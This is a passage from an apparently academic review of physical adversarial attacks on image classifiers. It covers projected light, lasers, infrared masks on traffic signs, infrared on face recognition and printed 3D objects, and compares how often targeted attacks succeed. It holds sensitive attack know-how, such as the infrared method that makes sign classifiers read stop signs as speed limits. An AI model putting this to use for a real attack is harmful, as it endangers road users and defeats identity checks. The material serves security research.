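Early projector attacks were much cruder. In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) projected a single coloured square and searched for the best colour and position by photographing the real object under each candidate. A network trained on CIFAR-10 classified a toy car as a truck with a score of 57%. "Truck" was by far the easiest target, because it already had a score of 11% before the attack and "automobile" had the other 89%. In a follow-up with a toy for each of the ten classes, light disrupted the classification of six. Plain white light was often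 about as effective as the optimised square.

Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, tested this method on three ImageNet networks, using a coloured square that covered about 2.6% of the projected image. The attack never produced the target class. They found that the square could lower the score of the source class but rarely raised the score of a particular wrong class, because its pattern was too simple.

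Their own method trains a neural network to predict the photograph that each projected pattern will produce, using 500 examples from the scene. They can then optimise the pattern on a computer. Each step does one of two things:

- If the target's predicted score is below 0.9, or the change in the picture is smaller than a set threshold, the step raises the target's score.
- Otherwise, the step makes the pattern fainter.

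The search keeps the faintest pattern that still works in the simulation. A higher threshold therefore produces a stronger and more visible pattern.

In *SPAA*, Huang and Ling tested 13 scenes with ten targets each, and give no rule for choosing the targets. The supplement shows one targeted attack per scene, and these examples include exactly ten different targets: "kite" (the bird), "zebra", "cock", "table lamp", "school bus", "goldfish", "projector", "orange", "mushroom" and "golden retriever". All the scenes probably shared this list. The source objects were mostly household items such as a bucket, a pillow and a remote control, so most targets were far from them in meaning.

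| Threshold | Inception v3, targeted | ResNet-18, targeted | VGG-16, targeted | Average, targeted | Average, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 73% | 69% | 61% | 95% |
| 7 | 68% | 92% | 83% | 81% | 100% |
| 9 | 76% | 95% | 90% | 87% | 100% |
| 11 | 77% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 100% |

At the lowest threshold, where the patterns were faintest, 39% of the targeted attacks failed, compared with 5% of the untargeted ones. In about half of the targeted failures, the target was among the network's five highest-scoring classes, and most of the failed attacks succeeded when the patterns were stronger. This suggests that the faint patterns moved the network's output toward the target class, but not far enough.

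At the highest threshold, ResNet-18 output the target class for 127 of the 130 pairs of scene and target. The attack could therefore reach nearly every target on the list for every object, at least in the photograph taken from that one position. For Inception v3, raising the threshold from 9 to 11 added only one successful pair and left 30 failing, so extra strength may not be enough for those.

Huang and Ling also tested an attack that ignores the feasible set at first. They edited the photograph digitally until the network classified it as the target, then looked for a projected pattern to reproduce the edited picture. This attack reached 32% of the targets on average, while their own method reached 81% with changes of about the same size. Some of the edits were in shadows, where the projector's light couldn't fall. The software that converted the edited picture into a projection also handled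 hidden areas badly, so the feasible set doesn't account for the whole gap.

### One pattern for many views and several networks

If the camera moves, part of the pattern may disappear behind the object or leave the frame. In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for a single pattern that works on three networks at once, and concentrated it on the parts of the object that those networks rely on most. They photographed ten objects from five angles and at two other focal lengths. Their untargeted attack succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 65% for Huang and Ling's method.

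The paper also tests ten targets, but it doesn't name them or explain how they were chosen. It reports the targeted results only as curves that combine all the targets, so they don't show which classes the attack reached. According to the text, targeted attacks were less successful than untargeted ones.

One failure they describe is useful. They aimed for "rooster" with a teddy bear and might get "hen" instead. A pattern that just pushes the target ahead of its rivals in the simulation can easily lose that lead in a real photograph. To prevent this, Li, Zhao and colleagues divide all the logits by a number *T*, called the temperature, before computing the target's score:

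$$\log\frac{e^{Z_t/T}}{\sum_k e^{Z_k/T}}$$

Suppose "hen" is the only serious rival to "rooster", which leads by 3 logits. At *T* = 1, "rooster" already scores 0.95, so widening the lead can raise its score only slightly. At *T* = 3, it scores 0.73 and needs a lead of 9 logits to reach 0.95. The search therefore keeps widening the lead, which makes the attack more tolerant of errors in the simulation.

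Han, Deng and Huang (2026) deal with the moving camera more directly in *VIPA*. They photograph the scene from 18 viewpoints under several projected patterns and build a 3D model that predicts how any pattern will look from any position. They then search for a pattern using the loss averaged over all 18 viewpoints and three networks: Inception v3, the vision transformer ViT and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt V2. This is expectation over transformation with modelled viewpoints of a real scene instead of random distortions.

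They tested five scenes, each from 20 viewpoints that they had not used in the search. For the envelope, these were up to 57° to one side. With three networks and three thresholds for faintness, each scene had 180 trials per kind of attack, or 900 in total. The networks reported some wrong class in 74.89% of the untargeted trials and the target in 32.00% of the targeted ones. Each scene had just one target, and Han, Deng and Huang give no rule for choosing it. They ran the two earlier methods on the same scenes:

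| Source and target | Untargeted, *VIPA* | Targeted, *VIPA* | Targeted, *CAPAA* | Targeted, *SPAA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey to sweatshirt | 91.11% | 55.56% | 36.11% | 5.00% |
| Hair spray to cocktail shaker | 63.33% | 40.00% | 23.89% | 12.78% |
| Envelope to file | 76.11% | 28.33% | 17.22% | 7.78% |
| Wardrobe to barrel | 70.56% | 18.33% | 11.11% | 4.44% |
| Water jug to coffeepot | 73.33% | 17.78% | 5.56% | 6.11% |
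| Average | 74.89% | 32.00% | 18.78% | 7.22% |

Huang and Ling's method reached 61 to 90% of its targets in their own tests, but only 7% when Han, Deng and Huang repeated it. The moving camera probably explains much of the drop, but the objects, targets and two of the three networks also differed, and the patterns were fainter. On a standard scale of perceived colour difference, the average change was 2.7 to 4.7 in Huang and Ling's tests and 1.6 to 2.0 in the repeat.

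The patterns in *VIPA* were fainter still, at about 1.6. Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 barely changed this figure, so the experiment doesn't show how many more targets a stronger pattern would have reached. Huang and Ling's results suggest it could have reached many more.

None of the five targets comes close to an 80% success rate, but these rates combine three networks, and an achievable set is defined for a single network. A rate of 55.56% for "sweatshirt" could in principle mean that the attack succeeded in every trial on one network and in a third of trials on the other two. For the hardest two pairs, the published figures rule out 80% on any single network. "Barrel" succeeded in at most 25% of the trials at any one threshold, or 15 of 60. Even if all 15 were on the same network, the success rate there would be 15 of 20 viewpoints, or 75%. The same calculation for "coffeepot" gives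 at most 60%.

### Whether a gap in looks and meaning explains the failures

Han, Deng and Huang also tried to make a classifier label a teddy bear as sunscreen, but every method they compared failed. They argue that the two classes differ too much in visual features and meaning for faint changes to cause this error. They didn't measure that difference, so the other pairs of classes are the best available test of their explanation.

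The water jug fits this explanation least well. Jugs and coffeepots have similar shapes and are both used to pour drinks, yet this pair had the lowest success rate of the five, slightly below wardrobe to barrel, two objects with much less in common. The light did affect how the networks classified the jug, since the untargeted attack succeeded in 73% of trials, close to the average. The targeted patterns on the jug were also the most visible in the experiment, with a colour difference of about 1.8, so they weren't unusually weak.

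Appearance explains these results somewhat better than meaning does. The sweatshirt and jersey pair, which came first, look much alike. Hair spray and a cocktail shaker, which came second, have different uses, but both are usually tall cylinders, often metallic. "File" fits neither explanation, because in ImageNet it means a filing cabinet, which neither looks like an envelope nor belongs to the same category, yet it did better than "coffeepot".

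Competition from similar classes may also explain the jug's result. ImageNet also contains "teapot", "pitcher" and "whiskey jug", and a pattern that makes a water jug look more like a coffeepot may raise all of their scores. An attack could then easily make the jug resemble a similar target class but struggle to produce that exact class, as when the target was "rooster" and the network chose "hen". A count of the wrong classes reported for the jug would help to check this, but *VIPA* doesn't include one.

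Results from a fixed camera are also evidence against a general barrier to targets far from the source in meaning. Huang and Ling made one network classify a bucket as a mushroom, and another classify a soccer ball as a table lamp. Both targets are at least as far from the source in meaning as most of the pairs in *VIPA*. A difference in appearance may well make a target harder to reach with a faint pattern from many angles, and this may be true of teddy bear to sunscreen. But testing only one target per object can't show whether the target or the object caused the difficulty. That would require testing near and far targets on the same object, with equally faint patterns.

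### Limits of the search as well as the light

Han, Deng and Huang also varied the number of viewpoints in the search. They used three new scenes because they had already dismantled the original five, so the resulting percentages aren't directly comparable with the 32% above.

| Viewpoints in the search | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Colour difference, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.74% | 10.18% | 1.39 |
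| 5 | 68.52% | 20.74% | 1.51 |
| 9 | 79.26% | 29.44% | 1.54 |
| 12 | 82.78% | 38.89% | 1.56 |
| 18 | 90.93% | 51.48% | 1.59 |

Searching for patterns with 18 viewpoints instead of one made targeted success five times as high, while untargeted success nearly doubled. The projector, objects and surfaces stayed the same, so the patterns that worked were already feasible and the single-viewpoint search had missed them. The patterns also became about 14% more visible, which may account for some of the gain.

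Adding the last six viewpoints raised targeted success by almost 13 percentage points, so more viewpoints might have raised it further. Han, Deng and Huang stopped at 18 because the software that builds the 3D model can fail to match the photographs when there are too many.

Their main experiment gives a second sign that the search fell short. They also made a separate pattern for each of the three networks, which should be easier than fooling all three with one pattern. These separate patterns reached the target in only 21.78% of trials, compared with 32.00% for the shared pattern. Each separate search could have found the shared pattern, so those searches must have missed something better. (The separate patterns were fainter, but only by about 0.03 in colour.) Optimising for several networks may have helped for the same reason as optimising for several viewpoints, by ruling out patterns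 that depend on small details of one simulation.

For some objects, it is hard to tell whether an attack failed because the projector could not produce a working pattern or because the search did not find one. Han, Deng and Huang list a dark basketball among their failures, whereas Gnanasambandam and colleagues treated a basketball as responsive to projected light and succeeded in half of their attacks on it. The two balls may have been different shades. A dark surface hinders *VIPA* by reflecting less of the pattern, which shrinks the feasible set, and by making the 3D model less accurate, so the search may miss patterns that the projector could still produce.

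## Infrared light and laser beams

Most attacks with lasers, reflected light and infrared lamps give the attacker far fewer choices than a projector does, and most have been untargeted. In 2026 Zimmer and colleagues used infrared light in a much finer pattern and reached most of the traffic-sign classes they targeted.

### Attacks with a few adjustable numbers

*Adversarial Laser Beam*, by Duan, Mao and colleagues, describes a visible beam by five numbers for its wavelength, angle, position, width and intensity. The search changes these numbers at random, keeps any change that lowers the score of the source class, and stops as soon as the classifier outputs a different class. With simulated beams on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack changed the label 95.1% of the time. With real laser pointers, which came in only three colours, it succeeded in 77% of outdoor tests.

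Much of this success does not depend on search. When Duan and colleagues drew the same yellow beam across all 1,000 photographs, the label changed in 59% of them.

The same is true of reflected light. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Catoptric Light*, simulate a patch of light with a chosen outline, colour and intensity. At the intensity they used for their physical tests, random triangles changed the label 79.9% of the time and optimised ones 87.9%. Success rose with the number of corners, from 70.3% for triangles to 83.5% for nine-sided shapes, averaged over nine intensities. They still used triangles in the physical tests because complicated shapes look unnatural and are hard to produce.

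*Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022) describes an attack that uses several laser spots, each with its own position and colour. In the physical version all the spots were green, so the attacker could vary only their positions.

Adjusting these few numbers is enough to lower the source class's score, but there may be no setting that produces a particular target class. Zimmer and colleagues give this as the reason earlier infrared laser attacks were untargeted. The evidence for this limit is indirect, because the three attacks above were never aimed at a chosen class.

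### Labels that the light favours

Duan and colleagues also counted which labels became more common when they added a beam to ImageNet photographs:

| Wavelength of the beam | Label that gained most | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380–470 nm (violet to blue) | Feather boa | 0.10% | 2.20% |
| 470–560 nm (mostly green) | Tennis ball | 0.10% | 2.46% |
| 560–650 nm (yellow to red) | Rapeseed | 0.13% | 1.94% |
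| 650–740 nm (deep red) | Volcano | 0.11% | 2.14% |

These labels appeared 15 to 25 times as often, but even the most common one was assigned to only about one photograph in 40. An attempt to make the classifier label an arbitrary object "tennis ball" would nearly always fail.

The tendency towards certain classes may be much stronger for particular objects. A yellow beam changed the label of a king snake to "corn", which has a somewhat similar texture, and a blue beam changed that of a loggerhead turtle to "jellyfish". Hu and Shi found that a picture of a triumphal arch was mostly classified as "cliff", whatever the colour of the light. Such classes are natural affinity targets for those objects, but single examples don't show how often attacks aimed at them would succeed.

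Infrared light on traffic signs leads more consistently to one wrong label. Kühr and colleagues tested their infrared display on two signs with two networks, two shapes and four distances. In 21 of these 32 combinations, the most common wrong label was "no vehicles", which in Germany is an empty white disc with a red rim. A bright patch over the number or the word "stop" makes a sign look rather like this. Kühr and colleagues note that infrared gives little control over colour, so the attacker mostly chooses shapes.

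The simulation by Kühr and colleagues predicted different labels from those seen in the physical test. For the stop sign, one network most often reported "road work" in the simulation but "no vehicles" in front of the real display. They attribute this to a difference in how the sign's red looked in the two sets of photographs. An attacker who used the simulation to choose an affinity target would have chosen the wrong one.

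### Infrared light and chosen faces

Attacks on face recognition are a partial exception to the untargeted pattern. These systems turn a photograph into an embedding and report the enrolled person whose embedding is nearest, if it is near enough. *Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) used infrared LEDs on a cap to make a system mistake the wearer for someone else. According to *Invisible mask* (2019), a summary of that work, the chance of success for a given pair of faces ranged from over 70% down to 14%, depending on how far apart their embeddings were before the attack.

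In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) class that attack as untargeted and point out that its physical test had one attacker and four successful targets. Their own attack uses an infrared laser in a pair of glasses. They first varied only the current through the laser, trying 190 settings with each of 15 attackers against five randomly chosen targets. The attack never reached two of the targets, and it reached the other three in 6, 17 and 22 of the 2,850 attempts per target.

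According to Wang and colleagues, the two complete failures occurred because the attackers' embeddings were too far from the target's for a small perturbation to close the gap. They therefore simulate the laser first and choose pairs of attacker and target that look promising, much as affinity targeting chooses classes for an object.

### A mask of small squares

Zimmer and colleagues shine an infrared lamp through a film printed with small opaque squares. The squares block the infrared, so the corresponding parts of the sign keep their ordinary colour while the rest changes. For each colour channel *c*, the model of a lit point is

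$$\text{IR}_c=\text{VIS}_c+\rho_c\,\text{VIS}_{\text{red}}$$

VIS is the colour without the lamp, and *ρ* sets how much light the lamp adds to each channel. The model assumes that a surface reflects infrared in proportion to how much red it reflects. With invented values of 0.8 for red and 0.3 for green and blue, it gives:

| Surface | Red, green, blue without the lamp | With the lamp |
|---|---|---|
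| White | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Red | 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Black | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.09, 0.07, 0.07 |

Under infrared light, white turns pink, red becomes a brighter red and black stays almost black. At each point the attacker can choose only between the original colour and the altered one, whereas a visible-light projector offers a whole range.

The attacker's freedom is in how the squares are arranged. In the main simulations, a sign is 32 pixels wide and a square is 2 pixels wide, which gives a grid of 256 positions. There are about 10²⁵ ways to place 16 squares on it and about 10⁶¹ ways to place 192, though the number of different patterns is smaller because squares that miss the sign have no effect. More squares allow more shapes and finer detail, including vertical edges that a flickering lamp can't produce, but they add no new colours.

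The attacker needs only the classifier's scores, and the search is simple:

1. Place the squares at random.
2. Take some away at random and put the same number in random new positions.
3. Keep the new pattern if it improves the target's score relative to the highest score of any other class.
4. Repeat until the target comes first or the queries run out.

The search moves half the squares at the start and one at a time by the end.

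A finer grid doesn't always improve success. When Zimmer and colleagues covered the same total area with single pixels instead of 2-pixel squares, success in one targeted test fell from 96.1% to 87.0%. Single pixels can copy any pattern made of larger squares, so the search missed patterns that would have worked. With 4-pixel squares, success was 87.1%, and the coarser grid itself may have been the limit.

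### Simulated attacks on speed limits and stop signs

The simulations cover three dangerous kinds of mistake on both sign datasets. The GTSRB tests use eight speed limits and the stop sign, with 150 photographs of each. In near-darkness, at 10 lux, 192 squares gave these results:

| Attack | GTSRB | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Any other speed limit to the lowest | 96.1% | 100% |
| Any other speed limit to the highest | 99.9% | 100% |
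| Stop to a speed limit | 76.4% | 98.5% |
| Any sign to any wrong class (untargeted) | 95.1% | 98.0% |

The search looks for a separate pattern for each photograph and stops at the first one that works, so the rates show how often some pattern can produce the target in a given photograph. A target class must pass a stricter test to belong to the achievable set, because a single pattern has to keep producing it when the view changes. The 10 lux setting is an extrapolation, since Zimmer and colleagues measured their lamp's effect only between 100 and 6,000 lux, but this hardly matters because the results at 1,000 lux are almost the same.

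How much the extra squares help depends on the attack. On GTSRB at 2,000 lux:

| Squares | To the lowest limit | To the highest limit | Stop to a speed limit | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 57.1% | 87.2% | 59.1% | 86.9% |
| 32 | 76.8% | 95.1% | 63.5% | 90.6% |
| 64 | 88.7% | 98.4% | 67.0% | 92.8% |
| 192 | 92.5% | 99.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% |

Going from 16 squares to 192 adds 35 percentage points for the lowest speed limit but only 10 for the stop sign. Near-darkness, which strengthens the lamp's effect, raises the stop sign's figure only from 69.2% to 76.4%. So most of the remaining failures seem to come from the perturbation's direction rather than its strength.

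A longer search might not make many of the failed attacks succeed. At 10 lux, the stop-sign attacks used 376 queries on average. If every failure used the full 1,000, the successes averaged only about 180, so successful attacks usually succeeded early.

The difference in colour between signs didn't prevent the attack on the LISA classifier, which reported a stop sign as a speed-limit sign 98.5% of the time. American speed-limit signs are white rectangles with no red, and infrared can't turn the red face of a stop sign white. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the better LISA results partly to its shorter list of classes, which leaves fewer alternatives to the target class. The published average combines the eight German speed limits, so some of them may almost always work as targets while others rarely do.

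### Brighter surroundings

As the ambient light grows, *ρ* falls and the two colours available at each point move closer together, until the pattern fades away. On GTSRB, with 192 squares:

| Light on the sign | To the lowest limit | To the highest limit | Stop to a speed limit | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 95.1% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.5% | 99.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% |
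| 3,000 lux | 81.4% | 95.9% | 57.2% | 89.0% |
| 4,000 lux | 41.1% | 62.7% | 15.1% | 67.9% |
| 5,000 lux | 4.7% | 10.4% | 1.3% | 28.6% |

As the ambient light rises from 10 to 4,000 lux, the untargeted attack loses 29% of its successes. The targeted attacks lose 37% for the highest limit, 57% for the lowest and 80% for the stop sign. One would expect this if a weaker lamp can still push a photograph over the nearest decision boundary but not over a more distant one. It also means that an attacker may reach a target at dusk but not on a bright day, even when some other mistake is still easy to cause. Even 5,000 lux is well below the roughly 18,000 that Lovisotto and colleagues gave for a sunny day.

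The columns aren't directly comparable, however, because the untargeted test includes every kind of sign, while two of the targeted tests include only speed limits, which seem easy to attack. That is how the attack on the highest limit can succeed more often than the untargeted one at 10 lux, which shouldn't happen with the same photographs and a good search. On LISA at 5,000 lux, the attacks on speed limits still succeed 57 to 63% of the time and the untargeted attack only 41%. The stop sign attack on LISA does follow the GTSRB pattern. Between 10 and 4,000 lux, its success rate falls from 98.5% to 59.3%, while that of the untargeted attack falls from 98.0% to 81.7%.

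### Whether the pair of signs matters

Zimmer and colleagues say that getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign is the hardest of their attacks, probably because the two kinds of sign are so different. They also say that the choice of signs has "only a minor effect" on success. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and their results don't fully support either.

For the second statement they cite how often individual speed limit signs were classified as "speed limit 20" at 2,000 lux. The rate was about 99% for the 30 and 70 signs and 81% for the 60 sign. With 150 photographs of each sign, that is roughly 1 failure each for the 30 and 70 signs against 28 for the 60 sign, too large a difference to be chance. All seven pairs have the same target and the same type of source sign, so they can't show what happens with dissimilar signs.

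To test dissimilar signs, Zimmer and colleagues attacked two more German ones, "priority road" (a yellow diamond) and "yield" (a triangle). With the same brightness and number of squares, all the GTSRB results can be put side by side:

| Source | Targets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Other speed limits | Speed limit 120 | 99.6% |
| Priority road | Yield, road works, speed limits 30 and 120 | 95% |
| Other speed limits | Speed limit 20 | 92.5% |
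| Yield | Priority road, road works, speed limits 30 and 120 | 81% |
| Stop | Eight speed limits | 69.2% |

The "priority road" sign, a yellow diamond, looks no more like a speed limit sign than a stop sign does, yet it was easier to change into its four dissimilar targets than most speed limits were to change into "speed limit 20". Difference in appearance therefore can't fully explain why the stop sign is hard to change. Something about the stop sign itself, or about how this classifier recognises it, probably matters too.

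Success ranged from 69% to almost 100% depending on the target. The target mattered even when the source signs were nearly the same. With only 16 squares, attempts to have speed limit signs classified as "120" succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 57% for "20".

For the yield sign, only "priority road" passed 60% in the tests of GhostStripe, which uses flickering light. In the infrared tests, the sign's four targets averaged 81%, so at least three of them passed 60% if all four had equal weight. Shapes with vertical edges may account for some of the difference, but the infrared attack also had an easier task because it could fit a new pattern to each simulated photograph.

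### Tests with real signs

For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues chose one pair of classes for each kind of attack, such as speed limit 100 to speed limit 30, and made ten patterns for each pair. They optimised the patterns with expectation over transformation, using up to 2,500 queries. The light on the sign averaged 1,000 lux both indoors and outdoors.

| Attack | Indoors | Outdoors | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
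|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a low speed limit | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| To a high speed limit | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop to a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Untargeted | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

The first two columns give the share of the ten patterns that worked, and the last two give the share of video frames in which the attack worked. In a separate outdoor test, the classifier labeled a yield sign "priority road" 70% of the time.

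The stop sign's 100% in the physical test does not necessarily conflict with the simulation's 73.4% average at 1,000 lux. That average covers eight speed limits, but the physical test used only one. If that one always worked in the simulation too, the other seven would average about 70%. The physical patterns also came from a longer search on larger pictures. Ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 74%.

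The success of targeted attacks depended on the camera's position. Indoors, the patterns for a high speed limit worked in an average of 91% of trials over 17 positions, but in only 50 to 70% at four of them. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the lower rates to a steep angle at one position and to the lamp's reflection on the sign at the others. Untargeted patterns averaged 96% over the same positions. Zimmer and colleagues did not run this test on the stop sign's targeted patterns, although the drive-past videos also cover a range of distances and angles.

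At a threshold of 80%, the physical tests support one achievable target for each of three signs, in moderate light. They don't show how many of the other 41 wrong classes would work, or whether an attacker could reach the same targets without access to the classifier's scores. Zimmer and colleagues tried patterns made for one network on three others, with 56 to 77% success, but only in the untargeted setting and in simulation.

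All the infrared attacks on signs also depend on a camera that records infrared. Kühr and colleagues photographed their display with and without an infrared-blocking filter, using the same type of sensor. The two networks misread the sign in every picture taken without the filter and read it correctly in every picture taken with it. Zimmer and colleagues argue that many car makers leave the filter out because it costs money and makes cameras worse at night.

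## Printed images and printed object surfaces

An attacker who prints the whole surface of an object controls the colour at nearly every point, and so has more freedom than one using infrared or flickering light. In simulation, this control was enough to reach most randomly chosen ImageNet classes, but tests on manufactured objects cover far fewer targets.

### What a printer can change

Athalye and colleagues treat the photograph of a printed object as a simple function of its colours. If *x* lists the colours on the surface, the picture of the object in one pose is

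$$Mx+b$$

The matrix *M* records which points of the surface each pixel shows, and *b* is a constant that includes the background. Points on the far side of the object have no effect on the picture. The attacker chooses *x* once, but *M* changes whenever the camera moves, so the same colours have to work for many different matrices. Printing can't change *b* or the object's outline, so a printed baseball stays round even if objects in the target class usually have a different shape.

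The printer's colour range also limits *x*, though a narrower range doesn't always weaken an attack. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured one printer's range by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. They then designed decals to hide vehicles from software that analyses aerial pictures, using either the measured colours or an evenly spaced digital set. The measured colours made the attack stronger on three of six networks that label every pixel, and weaker on some other networks. Among colour sets that differed in hue but matched in number, lightness and saturation, success ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. These attacks had no target class, but the results suggest that which colours a printer can make matters more than how many.

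### Photographs of printed pictures

The earliest physical tests used flat pictures. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, altered ImageNet photographs, printed them on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3. They compared three attacks:

- FGSM, which takes one step away from the true class.
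- The basic iterative method, which takes many small steps away from the true class.
- The least-likely class method, which takes the same number of small steps towards the class with the lowest score.

Untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produced uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. The third attack therefore targets the least likely class, which is usually very different from the true one.

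The table shows the results when each pixel value could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each row comes from 102 randomly chosen pictures. The destruction rate is the share of pictures that the classifier got right again after they were printed and photographed, out of those it got right before the alteration and wrong after it.

| Attack | Correct, altered file | Correct, photograph of altered print | Correct, photograph of unaltered print | Destruction rate |
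|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The least-likely class attack was the most effective on digital images, but it lost the most effectiveness when the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle changes that the printer and camera easily destroy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two iterative attacks took the same number of steps of the same size and their results still differed widely. The most likely reason for the difference is that the least-likely class is a distant target, although each test used its own randomly chosen pictures.

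The experiment checked only whether the classifier reported the true class, not whether it reported the attacker's target. If an attack meant to make a dog look like an aeroplane led the classifier to report a cat, it still counted as a surviving attack. In a second test, the researchers kept only pictures on which the digital attack had worked with high confidence. After printing, the classifier got 87.5% of the least-likely class pictures right, so it can have reported the target for at most 12.5%. Some of that 12.5% were probably ordinary mistakes, since the classifier also misread 4.2% of the unaltered prints.

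Kurakin and colleagues did not adapt their pictures for printing. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the test but used a real printer and camera in the search for adversarial changes. At each step they printed the pictures, photographed them and calculated the loss from the photographs. To choose the next change, they assumed that brightening a pixel in the file would also brighten it in the photograph.

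The experiment used six pictures, five of which the network recognised when they were printed unaltered. When pixel values were changed by at most 4 out of 255, the network still classified three of the printed pictures correctly under ordinary PGD, and none under the version that learned from photographs. Much of the loss of attack success that Kurakin and colleagues saw after printing may therefore have come from a search that didn't account for the printer. But this attack was untargeted, so the result doesn't show whether an attack aimed at a distant target class would survive printing as well.

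### Random targets in simulation

Athalye and colleagues tested far more target classes, again on Inception v3. They chose a random target class for each of the first 1,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set and tested every altered picture under 1,000 random distortions. They also chose 20 random target classes for each of ten 3D models (a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi) and tested each model-target pair in 100 random poses.

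| | Flat pictures | 3D models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of object and random target | 1,000 | 200 |
| Average targeted success | 96.4% | 83.4% |
| Standard deviation between pairs | 4.4% | 21.7% |
| Views still classified correctly | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Average change per pixel | 0.000056 | 0.0059 |

The researchers set no fixed limit on the change but penalised visible difference, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches what people perceive. They used the same penalty weight for all the flat pictures. For the 3D models they tried four weights per pair and, if any still produced the target in over 90% of test views, kept one that did. The paper says they kept the smallest such weight, but a larger weight gives a fainter pattern, so they probably meant the largest. The average change on the 3D models was about 100 times as large as on the flat pictures, and some of the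 patterns are easy to see.

Because the targets were random, these results are good evidence about which classes an attack can reach. For the flat pictures, the average and standard deviation imply that at least 93% of the pairs reached a success rate of 80%. For the 3D models, they imply only that between 38% and 95% did. The paper describes a long tail of pairs with low success, and with such a tail the typical pair usually does better than the average. Well over half of the 200 pairs therefore probably reached 80%, but a minority did much worse.

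In the attack on a 3D model, the classifier reported a class that was neither the target nor the true class in about 15% of views, and the true class in only 1%. This suggests that the attack missed because it pushed the classifier toward the wrong class, rather than because it was too weak.

### Two printed objects

Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two of these objects in colour. They again chose the target classes at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They photographed each object 100 times from many angles.

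| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, targeted as a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, targeted as an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The printed colours differed noticeably from those in the file and varied from one print to the next. Athalye and colleagues expect that a more accurate printer would have let them use fainter patterns.

The misses were often close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The projected pattern that produced "hen" instead of "rooster" was also a near miss. An attacker who only wanted the turtle to pass for some kind of gun would have a success rate above 82%.

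Two objects can show that a simulated result may survive manufacture, but they give little evidence of how many targets would. Even if both count as successes, the share of random object-target pairs that work this well could be as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. If success means that at least 80% of photographs are classified as the target, "espresso" isn't achievable with this baseball. "Rifle" is borderline, since 82 successes in 100 photographs fit a true rate from about 73% to 89%.

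### Twenty printed objects and other classifiers

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, printed ten times as many objects and tested them on networks that the attack hadn't used as well. Their method, TT3D, builds a 3D model of an object from a few photographs. A small neural network computes the model's surface colours from a grid of features. The attack adjusts the grid and the network, and moves points of the surface slightly.

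This indirect control makes the pattern less dependent on one classifier. When the researchers set the colour of each surface point directly, the simulated attack reached the target in 99.9% of views on ResNet-101 but in less than 9% on each of ten other networks. With TT3D, success fell to 89.0% on ResNet-101 but rose to between 52% and 89% on the other ten. These figures are averages over 100 objects, with targets chosen at random from the ImageNet labels.

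For the physical test, the researchers printed ten objects designed against ResNet-101 and ten against DenseNet-121. They circled each with a phone in front of three backgrounds and collected about 200 frames each time.

| Network attacked | Background 1 | Background 2 | Background 3 | Range on ten other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 81.30% | 76.45% | 91.55% | 21% to 90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.30% | 83.25% | 84.50% | 21% to 77% |

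An average of 91.55% over ten objects is possible only if at least six of them reached 80%, so ResNet-101 had at least six achievable pairs of object and target in front of the third background. The average of 76.45% in front of the second background is possible even if no object reached 80%. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they picked the 20 objects from the larger set. If they preferred objects that did well in simulation, the averages are higher than random targets would give.

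The attacks succeeded mainly by changing the object's colours. Changing only its shape, while keeping it natural-looking, hardly ever made a network predict an arbitrary target class. Adding small shape changes to the colour changes raised success on the other networks but lowered it slightly on ResNet-101 itself. Allowing more visible change also raised success, to above 80% in simulation on most of the networks.

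In *Targeted View-Invariant Adversarial Perturbations for 3D Object Recognition*, Green, Ergezer and Zeybey (2024) also report over 95% success with random ImageNet targets on pictures of 3D objects from several angles. However, they added one fixed pattern to the whole picture. The pattern doesn't turn with the object, so nobody could print it on the object's surface.

### Starting from a logo or a blank sign

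All of these attacks start with an object that the classifier recognises. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) instead altered company logos and other things that aren't traffic signs until a classifier for the 43 German signs labelled them as a chosen sign. No label on the list is correct for a logo, so the attack doesn't have to move the image away from a correct class. Before the attack, the classifier gave the logos low scores, and its label changed with the angle and the brightness.

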